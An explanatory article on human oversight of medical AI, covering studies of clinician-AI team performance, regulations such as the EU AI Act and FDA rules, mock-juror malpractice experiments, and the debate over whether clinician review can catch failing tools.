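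An article in Medical Economics reports the argument that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician tends to make outcomes worse. It draws on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. The physician Rajiva Gupta, in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. But fewer than half of the human-AI teams did better than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. These findings are compatible, because a doctor can make better decisions with a tool than without it and still do worse than the tool would alone.

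It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary care. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can beat people using the same AI in studies of complex reasoning tasks, but notes that these studies don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. In a written case, someone has already questioned the patient and chosen which findings to include.

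### What medical boards and laws require

In the US, state medical boards license doctors and can discipline them. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards published a policy that makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. According to Ashoo, the federation accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation. The federation still expects them to interpret the output and justify their decisions.

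A doctor can often justify acting on an AI output without understanding the tool. If she gives antibiotics after a sepsis alert, she can point to the patient's low blood pressure and fever. Her justification is much weaker if she withholds chemotherapy only because of a survival forecast, since it then depends on evidence that the tool is accurate, which she probably can't produce herself.

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain decision-support programs are not medical devices if, among other things, they let a health professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on it. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify. The condition applies to the software and doesn't ensure that anyone carries out the review. A program that advises stopping a drug could plausibly meet it by showing the guideline and the kidney result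 behind the advice. A score that adds up many small decision trees seems less likely to meet it just by listing its inputs.

The European Union's AI Act deals with oversight more directly. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26(2) requires the organisations using those systems to assign people to do it. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, says a hospital must designate qualified staff to supervise each high-risk system, with the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off. The guide also recommends set procedures for overriding outputs.

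These duties are due to start on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and on 2 December 2027 for the other high-risk uses listed in the Act. They will make the hospital responsible for arranging competent oversight, so it can't just assume that whoever is on shift will notice a problem.

### Lawsuits over an overridden tool

A doctor who overrides a tool may worry about being sued if the tool turns out to be right. In November 2026, Bettelheim reported for Axios that mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who had disagreed with an AI (*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*).

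Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. Brown researchers presented more than 1,300 members of the public with two invented lawsuits. One involved a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and the other a radiologist who missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died of lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about the AI. The table shows the results for the brain bleed.

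| What participants read | Share siding against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, with the share of its negative results that are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of jurors sided against the radiologist when the AI had found the cancer. Bettelheim adds that jurors ruled against the doctor less often if they learned the AI's error rate.

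Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people think AI gets everything right, and the effect of the error rates fits this explanation. But some jurors may have reasoned more carefully. If software found the bleed, it was probably visible on the scan, so they could fairly ask why the radiologist missed it.

The study tested only cases that had reached court after a patient was harmed, and in every version the patient had the disease. A radiologist who correctly overrides a false alarm has no missed diagnosis to defend in court, and with many tools false alarms are far more common than correct flags. The results therefore don't show that doctors would be legally safer if they always followed the AI.

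Usual practice also matters to jurors. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views matter in Germany because judges there rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

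Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her physician had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

When the AI recommended the standard dose, US adults gave an average rating of 5.45 to the physician who accepted it and 4.74 to the one who rejected it. When it recommended a nonstandard dose, the averages were 5.16 and 5.03, a difference that could be due to chance. A doctor who overrides a tool to give standard care therefore seems to take little extra legal risk. A doctor who departs from both the tool and standard care needs a good reason, although the physician who did this still received an average rating above the midpoint of 4.

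German physicians also rated accepting the standard dose as more reasonable than rejecting it (6.03 versus 5.31). Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that the physicians judged accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice equally reasonable, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the US adults. The confidence interval includes differences of up to 0.67 in favour of accepting, nearly as large as the 0.72 difference for standard advice.

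Before overriding a tool, a doctor can look at the scan or the patient again and write down what she saw and why she disagrees. A later study by Bernstein's group found that jurors were easier on a radiologist who had read the scan twice. According to AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, nobody knows whether this helps when the AI has missed the abnormality. If the doctor disagrees partly because the tool raises many false alarms, the hospital's audit figures will be more convincing than her impression.

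Ordering a scan that a clinician doesn't think the patient needs is a poor way to reduce legal risk. Bernstein warns that such defensive medicine would raise costs and make patients anxious. Following the tool doesn't guarantee protection either. Medical Protection, a UK organisation that supports doctors in legal cases, warns that a clinician who follows a bad recommendation could become the "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim (paper quoted in Phillips, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, 2026).

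Claims against the makers of medical AI can be difficult. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a tool for detecting heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Phillips explains that courts in England and Wales have held that software is not a "product" under the main product liability law, though the Law Commission plans to review that area of law.

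In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for US law to hold makers and vendors liable when their AI products harm patients, and to hold hospitals responsible if they require staff to use a tool that causes harm. It also wants the law to protect physicians who decline an AI's recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. These are proposals from a doctors' organisation and are not yet law.

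### The dispute over clinician review

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before using them. David Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, 2026) that clinicians can't do this review reliably.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues give the example of a doctor who sees a lump in a patient's thyroid on ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool rates it as highly suspicious. If she follows the tool, the patient may have a biopsy he doesn't need. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the lump was cancer. Toro-Tobon and colleagues think this arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They write that it depends on a "fragile assumption" that clinicians with little time to spare can look after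 patients and also correct the errors of complex systems. A *Lancet* Viewpoint summarised in HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026) makes the same argument and describes reviews that often become a quick approval.

Supporters of review can reply that the clinician is often the only person who sees the patient before anyone acts on the output, and that a later audit comes too late to change that decision. The clinician may know that the patient has a single kidney, or that the low blood pressure on the chart came from a loose cuff.

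*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested how well review works when a tool breaks down. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They read that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then on 60%, 50% and finally none. In the last ten, the researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture as an extra clue that something was wrong.

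Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58% by the final block, when the AI was always wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, they rejected 58% of the AI's answers in that block, which was much better than letting the AI decide alone. But half of the participants had given their own answer before seeing the AI's, and by the end their final answers were less accurate than their first ones because they abandoned correct answers to follow the AI. After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly about changes.

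Defenders of clinician review can blame its failures on working conditions. In a commentary described in Duke Health's *Comment*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that meaningful oversight requires clinicians to have knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. On this view, a hospital that gives its doctors twelve seconds per alert has not really tried clinician review.

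Critics can answer that Schlicker's participants did badly even though they worked in a quiet room, could replay each recording as often as they liked and were free to disagree with the AI. They lacked accurate knowledge, because the figure of 96% was no longer true and they had no way to look up the current one.

Clinician review is worth keeping for errors that show up in a particular patient, but it is a poor way to discover that a tool has started to fail. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for judging clinician review. Clinicians working with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than clinicians without it. In their experiment, participants missed the first standard while the AI was reliable (81% against 90% for the AI alone) and the second once the AI deteriorated. A hospital can apply both standards to its own tool using cases with known answers.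 Until it has done so, it shouldn't assume that clinician review will catch errors.

### What each party can answer for

Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, divides the governance of medical AI among individual clinicians, hospitals, and central bodies such as the FDA. He argues that giving the physician final responsibility poorly reflects how modern medicine works. The table uses a similar division and adds makers.

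| Party | What it can establish or do |
|---|---|
| Clinician | Use the tool for its intended patients, compare text with its source, examine the patient, record her reasons, report errors |
| Hospital | Measure accuracy and missed cases on its own patients, check the data connection, give staff time and authority to disagree |
| Maker | Disclose the training data and test results, explain known faults, test each update |
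| Regulator | Set the evidence required before sale, compel disclosure, compare reports from many hospitals, order a product's withdrawal |

The faulty QRISK2 calculator shows why this division of responsibility matters. A GP who used it in 2012 could be held responsible for entering the right blood pressure and discussing statins properly with her patient, but not, reasonably, for the codes that TPP had mistranslated.

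Responsibility can also be shared. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* suggests that a physician may be liable as the final decision maker, a hospital for using an untested tool or failing to train its staff, and a developer for a flawed system. A clinician who knows her hospital has never tested a tool is still responsible for how much she relies on its outputs. She can ask for the test results in writing and, until she gets them, avoid using the tool for decisions that would be hard to reverse.
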